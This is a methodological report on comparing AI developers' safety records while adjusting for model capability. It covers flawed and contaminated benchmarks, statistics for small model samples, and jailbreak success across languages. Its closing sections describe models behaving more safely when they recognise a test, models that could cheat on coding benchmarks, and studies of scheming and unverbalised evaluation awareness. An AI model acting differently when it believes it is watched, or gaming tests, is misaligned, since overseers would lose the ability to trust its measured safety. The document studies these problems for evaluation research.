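A benchmark can also mark correct answers wrong, or wrong answers correct. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. Some tests required details such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that the task description didn't mention. If the other tasks are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to separate strong models fairly.

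Flawed checks can increase the effect of contamination on scores. A model trained on the original fix can reproduce the function name that the check requires, while an equally able model that wasn't trained on it can fail with a correct solution that uses a different name.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher classed 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers classed 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%. The best models had scored 80.3%, so if only 70% of the tasks are sound, these models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark.

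Weak checks could explain some of those passes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of 100 random tasks in which overly lenient checks were the most common problem. One task required that users with an invitation be able to register without an email address, but both of its checks supplied one. In OpenAI's audit, human reviewers named weak checks as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. So even careful auditors can disagree about whether a benchmark is too strict or too lenient.

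### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, and that older ones were more likely to be. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty of that gap:

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (first score − fifth score) / standard error of the difference

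The researchers calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, so that a few very large tests don't dominate the results. This choice greatly affects the index. Suppose the top five models on a 500-question test score between 90% and 93%. With the square root, the standard error is 8.3 points and the index is 0.88, which counts as high saturation. With all 500 questions, the standard error is 1.8 points and the index is about 0.06, which counts as low. When the researchers used the full number of questions for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same saturation category out of five, although their ranking by saturation stayed similar (rank correlation 0.92). The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

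Saturation also magnifies other errors. On the logistic curve used for the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a slope of 1, raising a score from 50% to 55% adds 0.2 units of capability, while raising it from 93% to 98% adds 1.3 units. A few leaked questions or faulty checks can therefore change a strong model's estimated capability a lot.

Developers often stop reporting saturated benchmarks, which leaves gaps in the data. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no published scores on MMLU or MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). The study cautions that developers may also omit a benchmark because of cost or marketing strategy. An analyst who assumes every missing score would have been high may credit a developer with a result it chose not to publish.

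### Scores published by developers

A developer can choose how it tests its own model. Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without web search and 38.6% with it, and a more expensive version, Grok 4 Heavy, scored 44.4%. All three figures can be correct, but comparing the highest with a score another model got without search would be misleading. A developer may also test many versions of a model on the same questions and release the best. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated use of one test set among the ways that information about a test reaches a model, even if the questions never enter its training data.

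Published scores can also be too low. Wang and Heckel cite a paper in which a small Llama model scored 0.6% on MATH-500 before reasoning training and 50.0% afterwards. When Wang and Heckel gave both versions the same practice, the scores were 40.5% and 46.3%. The original 0.6% was evidently a poor measure of the model's mathematical ability. There is less systematic evidence on how far developers' figures differ from independent reruns, so an analyst shouldn't assume a standard discount.

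### What the errors do to an adjustment

Suppose two groups of models come from equally careful developers, and the second group is more capable. In both groups, each unit of capability changes the failure rate by β = −10 points. The groups differ by δ = 1 unit in average capability, so the raw difference in failure rates is

βδ = −10 × 1 = −10 points

A perfect adjustment would remove all of this, but the analyst has only a capability score that contains random error. The score's within-group reliability, λ, is 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores within each group reflects true capability.

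The analyst estimates how failures change with the score by comparing models within each group. Since 30% of the variation in scores is noise unrelated to failures, the fitted slope is too shallow:

fitted slope = βλ = −10 × 0.7 = −7 points per unit

Random errors cancel on average, so the groups' mean scores still differ by 1 unit. The adjustment therefore removes −7 × 1 = −7 points of the raw difference, which leaves

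βδ − βλδ = βδ(1 − λ) = −10 × 1 × 0.3 = −3 points

The more capable group appears to fail 3 points less often at equal capability, although its developer took no more care. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) examined this problem in the social sciences in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. In some of their simulations, researchers would almost always have found an effect that did not exist. The risk was greatest with large samples and moderate reliability. A larger sample increases the risk because it makes the estimate of the false difference more precise without making the difference smaller.

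Now suppose contamination or favourable settings also inflate every score in the more capable group by k units. Equal inflation leaves the fitted slope unchanged, but the mean scores now differ by δ + k, so the adjustment removes too much:

false difference = βδ − βλ(δ + k) = βδ(1 − λ) − βλk

With k = 1, this is −3 + 7 = +4 points, which reverses the sign and makes the more capable group appear less careful than the other. The two errors cancel when k = δ(1 − λ)/λ, or about 0.43 units. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a shift of that size would raise a score of 50% to about 61%, roughly the inflation that Spiesberger and colleagues produced on MuSR.

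| Reliability of the score | No inflation | Inflated by 0.5 units | Inflated by 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −3.0 | +0.5 | +4.0 |
| 0.82 | −1.8 | +2.4 | +6.5 |
| 1.00 | 0 | +5.0 | +10.0 |

Averaging two scores with a reliability of 0.7 raises reliability to about 0.82 if their errors are independent. This shrinks the false difference when there is no inflation, but enlarges it when inflation is 1 unit, because a steeper slope multiplies the inflated gap in scores. Reducing random error without accounting for inflation can therefore make the comparison less accurate.

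Reliability also depends on which models are being compared. If true capability has a variance of 9 across a wide range of models and the error variance is 1, reliability is 9/10 = 0.9. Among frontier models whose capability has a variance of only 1, the same benchmark has a reliability of 1/2 = 0.5. So a reliability figure from a large public leaderboard is likely to be too high for comparing a few leading models.

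### Remedies and their limits

Private tests keep the exact questions out of training data. Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests were no more resistant to saturation than public ones, but the sample included only four private benchmarks. The MuSR experiment gives a stronger reason for caution, since training on public questions of the same type also raised scores on unseen ones. New questions are also absent from training data at first, but this advantage fades. *LiveBrowseComp* asked about events from the 90 days before it was built, and models trained since then may have the answers in their training data. OpenAI now favours tasks that professionals write privately and trained reviewers grade, which it admits takes a lot of resources.

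Rerunning every model under one protocol prevents some from being tested under more favourable settings than others. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, every run had the same processors, memory and 100-minute limit per task. The organisation also patched faults that let models cheat, but warned that its patches might be incomplete and that the official copies of the test might lack them. Two published SWE-Bench Pro scores may therefore come from different versions of the test. A common protocol also does not correct for what a model learned about the test in training, and a single harness may suit one developer's models better than another's.

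An analyst can check for inflation by computing one capability score from old public tests and another from recent or private ones. If a developer's lead shrinks sharply on the second score, inflation is a likely cause, although the newer tests may also measure different skills. Combining benchmarks dilutes inflation that affects only some of them. If one of four equally weighted benchmarks is inflated by 1 unit, the average is inflated by 0.25 units. But if a developer has prepared its models for all four and each is inflated by 1 unit, the average is also inflated by 1 unit.

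Errors-in-variables models correct for random error using an estimate of reliability. In the simplest version, the analyst divides the fitted slope by λ, which here changes it from −7 back to −10 and removes the false difference of −3 points. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat capability as an unobserved quantity that several scores measure imperfectly. Both approaches need a good estimate of reliability, which is hard to obtain from five or six models per developer. They also assume that the errors don't favour one group. If one group's scores were inflated by 1 unit, correcting the slope would increase the false difference from +4 points to +10.

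Because nobody knows the true inflation, a study should report how much would overturn its result. Let R be the raw difference in failure rates, b the fitted slope, and d the difference in mean scores. The difference corrected for both errors is

R − (b/λ) × (d − k)

Setting this to zero gives the inflation that would explain the whole result:

k = d − λR/b

In the example with inflated scores, an analyst would see R = −10, b = −7 and d = 2, and report an adjusted difference of −10 + 14 = +4 points against the more capable group. If the score were perfectly reliable, correcting for inflation of 2 − 10/7 = 0.57 units would reduce this difference to zero. With a reliability of 0.7, the inflation would have to be 1 unit. For a model that should score 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, these amounts correspond to 14 and 23 percentage points. The 10 or 11 points from the MuSR experiment would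 not be enough in either case. The 19-point advantage that newer models had on GSM8K before equal practice would be enough with perfect reliability, but not with a reliability of 0.7. The analyst would need evidence about how these models were trained before accusing the developer of taking less care.

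## Computing the adjusted comparison

An analyst who has a failure rate and a capability score for every model can adjust the comparison in three ways. Matching suits a handful of models from two developers, partial rank correlation suits a question about how two scores relate across models, and logistic regression suits a study that kept the result of every test case. Each method will produce a number from almost any data, so most of the analyst's work is checking whether the set of models justifies that number.

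### Matching models of similar capability

The matching method pairs each model from one developer with a model of nearly the same capability score from the other, then compares failure rates within pairs. In this invented example, the scores in a pair may differ by at most 3 points.

| A's model: score | A's failure rate | B's model: score | B's failure rate | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 34% | 132 | 40% | −6 |
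| 138 | 27% | 139 | 30% | −3 |
| 146 | 18% | 145 | 25% | −7 |
| 150 | 16% | no match | | |
| no match | | 158 | 12% | |

matched difference = sum of the differences / number of pairs = (−6 − 3 − 7) / 3 = −5.3 points

A's models fail 5.3 percentage points less often than B's at similar capability. The raw averages differ by only 3 points (23.75% against 26.75%), mainly because B's very capable model at 158 lowers B's average.

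A's matched models score slightly lower, by 0.7 points on average. Each point of capability lowers the failure rate by about 1 percentage point in these data, so A's lead at equal capability would be about 6 points. A tighter limit on the difference in scores would reduce this correction but discard more models. Making the limit tighter than the error in the scores would not help, and the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index extends about 3 points each way. The analyst should set the limit before looking at the failure rates, because with so few pairs the choice of limit can determine the result.

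Matching requires no assumption about the shape of the relation between capability and failure, and readers can check every pair. But there are few pairs, so the estimate is imprecise. Here a standard 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.2 to 10.5 points. Matching reveals even less about developers when each has only one model. Wang and colleagues found that o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had similar capability scores but scored 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19 for avoiding blackmail and leaks. Something other than that capability score matters, but three models cannot show whether it belongs to the developer or to the individual model.

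### Partial rank correlation

A researcher may want to know whether models that do well on a safety test also behave better elsewhere, beyond what their capability would predict. A partial correlation answers this. Call the safety score x, the behaviour elsewhere y and the capability score z, and write r_xy for the correlation between x and y:

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

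The product r_xz × r_yz is the correlation that x and y would have if capability were the only thing connecting them. Subtracting it leaves the part of their correlation that capability does not account for. The denominator rescales the result, because removing the variation that goes with capability leaves less variation in x and y.

Suppose the safety score and the outcome correlate at 0.50, and their correlations with capability are 0.70 and 0.60:

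partial correlation = (0.50 − 0.70 × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.49) × (1 − 0.36)) = 0.08 / 0.571 = 0.14

The safety score accounts for 25% of the variation in the outcome before the adjustment (0.50²) and 2% of the remaining variation after it (0.14²). If random error reduced the capability score's reliability to 0.7, the adjusted correlation would be 0.29 instead of 0.14, because adjusting for a noisy score removes too little of the variation related to capability.

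Using ranks instead of raw scores makes the result independent of how the capability scale spaces the models. Wang and colleagues ranked the models on each of the three quantities, giving tied models the average of their ranks. They fitted one straight line predicting the safety rank from the capability rank, and another predicting the outcome rank from the capability rank. Each model had two residuals, the differences between its actual and predicted ranks. The partial rank correlation is the rank correlation between these two sets of residuals. To see how easily chance could produce the result, they shuffled the outcome residuals among the models 99,999 times and counted how often the shuffled data gave a correlation at least as large as the original.

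Some analysts skip the second ranking and correlate the residuals directly, which gives the same result as putting rank correlations into the formula above. For one relationship across 18 models, the two versions gave 0.41 and 0.49. Both conventions are reasonable, so a difference this large is a good reason not to interpret the second decimal place.

A partial correlation has no units, so it doesn't show how many percentage points separate two developers. It also requires variables that run from low to high, so a developer's name can't be one of them.

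### Regression on individual test cases

A failure rate hides which test cases a model failed. Logistic regression uses every case, so it can allow for some cases being harder than others and for models that did not all take the same ones. A suitable equation for model m from developer d on test case i is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × C_m + γ_d + u_m + v_i

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The probability that this model fails on this case |
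| log(p / (1 − p)) | The logarithm of the odds of failure, also called the logit |
| β₀ | The starting level, for a model with a capability score of zero from the reference developer |
| β₁ × C_m | The model's capability score, multiplied by the change in the logit for each point of capability |
| γ_d | The developer effect, relative to the reference developer |
| u_m | The model's own departure from what its capability and developer predict |
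| v_i | How readily this case makes models fail |

The equation uses the logit because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, while a sum of contributions can go beyond those limits, as *Instruction Capacity* (2026) explains. The regression treats u_m and v_i as random draws from two normal distributions and estimates the spread of each.

A developer effect of −0.5 for A relative to B multiplies the odds of failure by e^−0.5, or 0.61. If B's model would fail 40% of the time, an equally capable model from A would fail 29% of the time, a gap of 11 percentage points. If B's model would fail 2% of the time, A's would fail 1.2% of the time, a gap of less than 1 point. Because the same effect can produce such different gaps, a study should also report the average gap in percentage points. To calculate it, the analyst predicts a failure probability for each developer on every case, then compares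 the developers' averages. If capability is a mediator, the result is only the direct effect.

The term u_m is important but easy to leave out. Without it, the regression treats 1,000 answers from one model as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence about its developer. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of mathematics questions in several languages, includes separate terms for model family, model, reasoning setting, language, question template and each combination of model and language. Each term accounts for unexplained variation at its own level, so the regression compares an effect of language, for example, with the variation between languages.

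Another option is to fit a separate constant for each model instead of treating the differences between models as random draws. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) used constants for each model and each task, and found that requiring a reply in Spanish or Chinese instead of English lowered the success rate by about 11 points. This method works for comparing reply languages because every model replied in all three. It cannot estimate a developer effect, because each model has only one developer and one general capability score, so the model's constant absorbs the effects of both.

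The regression is closely related to the item response models behind some capability scores. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, point out that a Rasch model is a logistic regression with random terms for the test-taker and the item. Their model, for jailbreak prompts in ten languages, gives each prompt its own slope.

### Why the number of models limits the conclusion

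Suppose a study compares two developers with five models each. Equally capable models from the same developer differ in their failure rates by a standard deviation of 10 points, and the typical failure rate is 20%. With 100 test cases, chance adds an error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 points, to each model's measured rate. The standard error of the gap between the developers is then

√(2 × (10² + 4²) / 5) = 6.8 points

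With 10,000 test cases, the 4 becomes 0.4, but the standard error falls only to 6.3 points. Doubling the number of models while keeping 100 cases lowers it to 4.8. Real studies are often in a similar position. In Wang and colleagues' data, the error from the limited number of test cases was at most a quarter of the spread between models on the tests where they could calculate it.

The same limit applies to correlations. Two unrelated quantities will often correlate by chance across a few models, and the usual 5% threshold is the size that chance would exceed only one time in 20. For n independent models it is

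threshold = t / √(t² + n − 2)

where t comes from a standard table and is a little above 2 for most studies of this kind. Adjusting for capability uses up one more model's worth of information, which raises the threshold slightly.

| Models | Threshold for a correlation | Threshold after adjusting for one capability score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 13 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

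The partial correlation of 0.14 in the earlier example would reach the threshold only with nearly 200 models. With 20 models, it is compatible with both no relation and a fairly strong one, so it would be wrong to report that the safety score "adds nothing beyond capability".

A true correlation exactly equal to the threshold would still fall short of it in about half of studies. Wang and colleagues calculated that with 18 models, a correlation had to be about 0.62 for their study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Small studies also overestimate the correlations they detect. With seven models, any measured correlation that reaches the threshold is at least 0.75, even if the true correlation is 0.3.

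### Models with common ancestors

All these thresholds assume that the models are independent, but many models share a developer, a base model or training data. Biologists met the same problem when they compared traits across species. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, gave the example of 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives. Two traits varied at random as the species evolved, and they were not significantly related within either group. But the groups had drifted apart in both traits, forming two clusters of points. A line can always be drawn through two clusters, so an ordinary regression found a significant slope. Felsenstein calculated that the data contained closer to 3 independent points than 40.

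Switching to ranks barely helped, since a rank correlation on the same data almost reached significance. Sampling species at random would not have helped either, because every sample would still come from the same two groups. The equivalent for AI would be 40 models fine-tuned from two base models, one more capable and more cautious than the other. Capability and caution would appear to be related across the 40 models, but the only evidence would be one difference between two base models.

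The effect of relatedness between AI models depends on the test. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random guessing. Having the same developer added about 7 percentage points to this rate, and having the same base architecture added about 8. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across developers, so frontier models from rival companies may provide less independent evidence than they appear to. In a second dataset, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

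By contrast, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, found no clear difference between models of the same family and other models. Neither study measured safety failures, so an analyst should estimate the similarity from the failure data when there are enough models.

If n results correlate with one another at ρ, their average is about as informative as the average of this many independent results:

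effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In the study of numerical estimates, errors in repeated answers from one model correlated at 0.906, so 30 answers were equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1, independent answers. Five models from one developer whose failure rates correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent models. Different settings of one model are closer to repeated answers than to new models. The 61 configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested came from only 16 base models, and changing the sampling settings hardly changed a model's estimated safety. They got much the same findings when they refitted their statistical model to one configuration of each base model. Any study with many variants should include this check.

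A developer term in the regression accounts for some of this relatedness. Linguists use family terms similarly when they compare languages, and *Computational Typology* (2025) warns that these terms ignore the structure inside each family. A developer term likewise treats two versions of one model as no more alike than two models the same company built years apart. Adding terms for the base model and the variant helps if the sample has enough of each to estimate them.

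Resampling whole developers shows how uncertain a correlation is when models from the same developer resemble each other. The analyst draws developers at random with replacement, includes all the models of each developer drawn, recalculates the correlation, and repeats. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Wang and colleagues did this for an adjusted correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. Shuffling individual models gave a p-value of 0.0005, which looks like very strong evidence, but resampling the eight developers gave an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. The method needs a fair number of developers, because with three there are only ten different samples, too few for a meaningful interval.

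The right unit to resample depends on the claim. A study of a safety method that only some developers use has as many independent units as it has developers, so the analyst should resample developers. If the claim is only that developer A's models fail less often than developer B's, there are no other developers to resample, and the analyst should resample separate model generations within each company.

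Leaving out one developer at a time is simpler and often reveals more. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared attack success with cultural sensitivity, the share of relevant replies in which a model detected a local taboo hidden in an ordinary request. The correlation across ten models was −0.74, well past the threshold, but it weakened to −0.27 without the three models whose weights are public.

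A stricter test is to predict results for a developer whose data was not used to fit the model. Zhang and colleagues measured prediction on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their model scored 0.94 when they withheld answers at random, but 0.83 when they withheld every answer from one developer's models. In the second test, a simple table of how often the other developers' models responded safely to each prompt in each language did better, at 0.86.

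Felsenstein's solution was to compare relatives. The difference between two sister species reflects only what happened after they split, so it is independent of the difference between another pair. For AI models, this would mean checking, in each of several families, whether the failure rate falls when capability rises from one version to the next. Huey, Garland and Turelli (2019), in *Revisiting a Key Innovation in Evolutionary Biology*, note that the full method requires a family tree with known branch lengths and assumes that traits change as a random walk along the branches. AI developers rarely publish such a tree, and a model trained on another company's outputs has ancestors in two families, which a tree cannot represent. Comparing successive versions is still useful without the full method, although the versions usually differ in safety training as well as capability.

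### Missing overlap, curves and floors

When two developers' models do not overlap in capability, matching finds no pairs, but regression still produces an estimate by extrapolating. A study should therefore report each developer's range of capability scores and the number of models in the shared range. In the matching example, the shared range runs from 132 to 150 and contains six of the eight models.

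Even with good overlap, capability may matter more for one developer's models than for the other's. Suppose A's failure rate falls from 30% at a score of 130 to 20% at 150, while B's falls from 40% to 10%. A's rate is 10 points lower than B's at 130 and 10 points higher at 150, but an equation with one slope for both developers would put the gap at zero. Adding a term that multiplies developer by capability lets the slopes differ, and the analyst can then report the gap at several levels of capability. But estimating separate slopes takes many models. Wang and colleagues found that, among four Mistral models, each more capable model behaved less safely than the one before, but four models would fall into perfect order in one direction or the other one time in 12 by chance.

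A straight-line adjustment can fail to correct for capability at all if the relation between capability and failure is curved. Suppose weak models complete 10% of harmful tasks because they lack the skill, mid-capability models complete 50%, and strong models complete 10% because they recognise the harm and refuse. The correlation between capability and failure is zero, so the adjustment changes nothing. If developer A sells weak and strong models and developer B sells mid-capability ones, A appears 40 points safer at "equal capability" even though both are equally careful. Replacing capability scores with ranks does not help, because the relation rises and then falls. Matching on capability would show that A and B have no comparable models. Plotting failure rates against capability before fitting anything would reveal the curve, and a regression can then include the square of the capability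 score.

Failure rates close to zero cause a different problem. On the American prompts in *XL-SafetyBench*, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 0.4% of the time, or about twice in 450 attempts. Further gains in capability could barely lower that rate, so including many such models flattens the estimated effect of capability. Logits spread low rates out again, but a model with no failures has a logit of minus infinity. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) handles extreme rates by assuming in advance that enormous model effects are unlikely. Its estimates ran from +3.89 for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra to −3.98 for Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Each of these estimates had a standard error of 1.16, compared with 0.45 for Sonnet 5 in the middle, so the gap between the extreme models is large but its exact size is uncertain.

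When many models get perfect scores, a harder test is a better remedy than a statistical adjustment. Wang and colleagues tested 22 models, and half of them refused every request when given a single jailbreak template. When the scores were averaged over three templates, no model had a perfect score.

### Language ability and jailbreaks in XL-SafetyBench

*XL-SafetyBench* covers ten countries, each with its main language and 450 jailbreak prompts about local harms, such as a Korean fraud involving housing deposits. Choi and colleagues ran the prompts on ten frontier models. They also gave each model the same 500 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, in all ten languages. Together, these tests gave an accuracy and an attack success rate for each of the 100 model-language pairs.

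Across the 100 model-language pairs, accuracy and attack success correlated at −0.47. Most of the variation in attack success came from the ten models, whose averages ranged from 2.8% to 98.8%, compared with 34.5% to 57.0% for languages. The 5% significance threshold for ten observations, 0.63, is therefore more appropriate than the threshold for 100 independent observations, about 0.20, and the correlation doesn't reach it.

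The researchers then removed the averages of each model and each language:

adjusted value = value − model's average − language's average + overall average

For GPT-5.4 in Arabic, this gives 63.8 − 47.1 − 57.0 + 44.8 = 4.5. Attacks on the model in Arabic succeeded 4.5 points more often than expected from its overall vulnerability and the overall success of attacks in Arabic. When accuracy is adjusted the same way, the correlation between adjusted accuracy and adjusted attack success is −0.03.

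So a model that scored higher on MMLU in a particular language than its overall ability and the language's difficulty would predict was not noticeably harder to attack in that language. This is evidence against the idea that jailbreaks succeed in some languages mainly because a model understands those languages less well. Attack success still differed between languages after Choi and colleagues accounted for the model and its accuracy. Because each language stands for one country, we cannot tell from the study whether those differences come from the language or from the local content of the prompts.

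Subtracting each model's average removes every overall difference between more and less capable models, so the −0.03 does not show that general capability has no effect on attack success. An adjusted comparison of developers depends on those overall differences, and the study has only ten models for examining them.

The variation in accuracy that remained after the adjustment could be too noisy to reveal a weak effect on attacks. Average accuracy ranged only from 84.4% in Korean to 89.2% in English, and a score on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. But the remaining variation was probably not all noise, because the same procedure left a correlation of +0.23 between accuracy and cultural sensitivity, down from +0.84.

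Floors and ceilings also distort the adjusted values. Attacks in Arabic succeeded 12.2 points more often than average, and subtracting this amount from every model's result assumes that all models should show the same rise. The attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than tripled, from 2.8% on average to 9.1% in Arabic, yet its adjusted value is −5.9, as if the model had done unusually well in Arabic. An analysis on the logit scale would be more suitable for this model.

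A single case can also change a correlation substantially. In the averages Choi and colleagues publish for the ten languages, accuracy and attack success correlate at −0.43, but at −0.05 without English.

The selection of attack prompts may favour some developers. Choi and colleagues kept only prompts that had succeeded against one of three other models, two from OpenAI and one from Google. If a jailbreak that works on one model tends to work on related models, this selection would raise the attack success rates of the OpenAI and Google models in the comparison, and adjusting for MMLU would not remove that bias.

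## Differences in how models were trained

Two models can reach the same capability score by very different training. One developer may spend months teaching its model to refuse harmful requests, while another trains on a rival's outputs or starts a year later with better data. Any of these choices can change the failure rate without changing the capability score, and the difference then becomes part of the developer effect. Whether it belongs there depends on the question. A regulator asking which developer takes more care might treat the main ones like this:

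| Training difference | Treatment when comparing developers' care |
|---|---|
| Safety training | Keep it, because this is what the comparison is looking for |
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Keep it, but report ability and willingness separately |
| Reasoning training | Keep it when judging the whole model, hold it fixed when judging only the safety training |
| Distillation (training on another model's outputs) | Keep it, but don't count the two models as independent evidence |
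| Training on the attacks used in the test | Remove its effect by testing with new attacks |
| Release date | Compare models from the same period |
| Recognising that a test is under way | Remove its effect as far as possible |

Training on a published set of jailbreaks may teach a model to spot those particular wordings. Suppose model A fails on 1% of the published attacks and 15% of new ones, while model B, which never saw the published set, fails on 8% and 12%. A does 7 points better than B on the published attacks but 3 points worse on new ones. Adjusting for capability doesn't correct for this, because such training doesn't necessarily change the capability score. A's low failure rate on the published set still has some value, since real attackers copy published attacks.

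Distillation makes it harder to tell which developer's work a model's failure rate reflects. If developer B trains its model on the outputs of developer A's model, B's model may pick up the same habits, so a small gap between their failure rates is little evidence of how good B's own safety work is. A regulator could still reasonably hold B responsible for those habits.

Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more post-training, and they may have been trained on more text about published safety tests. A regression can include release date to account for these differences, but date and capability usually rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. If they correlate at 0.9, including both multiplies the standard error of each coefficient by about 1 / √(1 − 0.9²) = 2.3, so a study would need roughly five times as many models for the same precision. Comparing only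 models released within a few months of each other is simpler, if there are enough of them.

### Training that changes capability and failures together

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, to limit its misuse. In Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

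Such filtering can lower a failure rate even if the model is just as willing to do harm. If both versions agreed to half of all requests to attack a computer, and those attacks were as hard as Moonshot's tasks, the unfiltered version would complete about 45% of the requested attacks and the released one about 40%. Adjusting for a cybersecurity score would remove this difference, even though reducing that ability is the safety measure. Adjusting for a general capability score would preserve most of the difference if the filtering had little effect on general ability.

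The Kimi releases are also an example of how comparing successive models can mislead. The previous model, K3, solved 33.3% of the same tasks. Other changes then raised the score by 57.2 points, and the filtering lowered it by 9.5. Someone who saw only the two released models would find a rise of 47.7 points and might conclude that the filtering had failed. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two models share a base and differ mainly in post-training, with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

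On another of Moonshot's tests, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro. The drop could reflect more knowledge or more caution. Moonshot could estimate the effect of the filtering only because it had trained a version without filtering.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, then

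measured failure rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

where a is the share of cases in which it recognises the test. Take two equally capable models that both fail 20% of the time when unaware and 2% when aware. If the first recognises 5% of the cases and the second 60%, their measured rates are 19.1% and 9.2%. The second model looks twice as safe, although the two would behave identically in any setting that neither took for a test.

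*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) calls evaluation awareness a standing confounder for tests of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a model's own goals. Its effect on an adjusted comparison depends on its source. If awareness grows with capability, the regression attributes its effect to capability, which then appears to improve safety more than it actually does. If awareness differs between equally capable models because of their training, its effect becomes part of the developer effect.

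The evidence increasingly suggests that training matters as well as capability. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found a predictable relationship between evaluation awareness and model size in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, after excluding the Qwen family for anomalous results. A later study of 11 models, *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), did not find this pattern. In two of its three families, the internal signal of awareness either rose and fell as model size increased or was weaker in larger models.

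*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) tested how well 37 open models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5. Models with ten times as many parameters scored only about 0.07 higher, while instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. The best model scored 0.714, and humans scored 0.819.

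Some of that skill was just recognizing format. One instruction-tuned Gemma model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508 on prompts where a benchmark-like format no longer indicated a test. The largest models in the study had 32 billion parameters, so frontier models may well be better at this.

Measuring awareness well enough to adjust for it is difficult. The usual method is to count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning or answer, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) also examined the internal activity of six open models. In all six, a simple calculation on this activity distinguished test questions from ordinary chats better than chance. But across prompts, the strength of this signal had a correlation of less than 0.19 with how clearly the model expressed awareness.

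Training can also suppress remarks about being evaluated. In *Training Natural Schemers*, one judge found expressions of awareness in 6% to 23% of episodes for the original model and a control, but in at most 1% for a model specially trained for the study. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds that a model may behave more safely because of what it learned about evaluations in training, without remarking on it. An analyst who uses the rate of such remarks as a covariate will therefore probably adjust too little for evaluation awareness, as happens with a noisy capability score.

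### What happens when researchers change the awareness

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reviews studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more and got inflated safety scores. This correlation alone doesn't show that suspecting a test causes refusal, because an obviously harmful request may prompt both. Experiments that directly alter a model's awareness of being tested are more convincing.

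*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had grown stronger during alignment training, including one linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. This is good evidence that its low failure rate depended partly on the suppressed patterns, but suppressing a model's sense that something is suspicious might also make it less wary of real harm.

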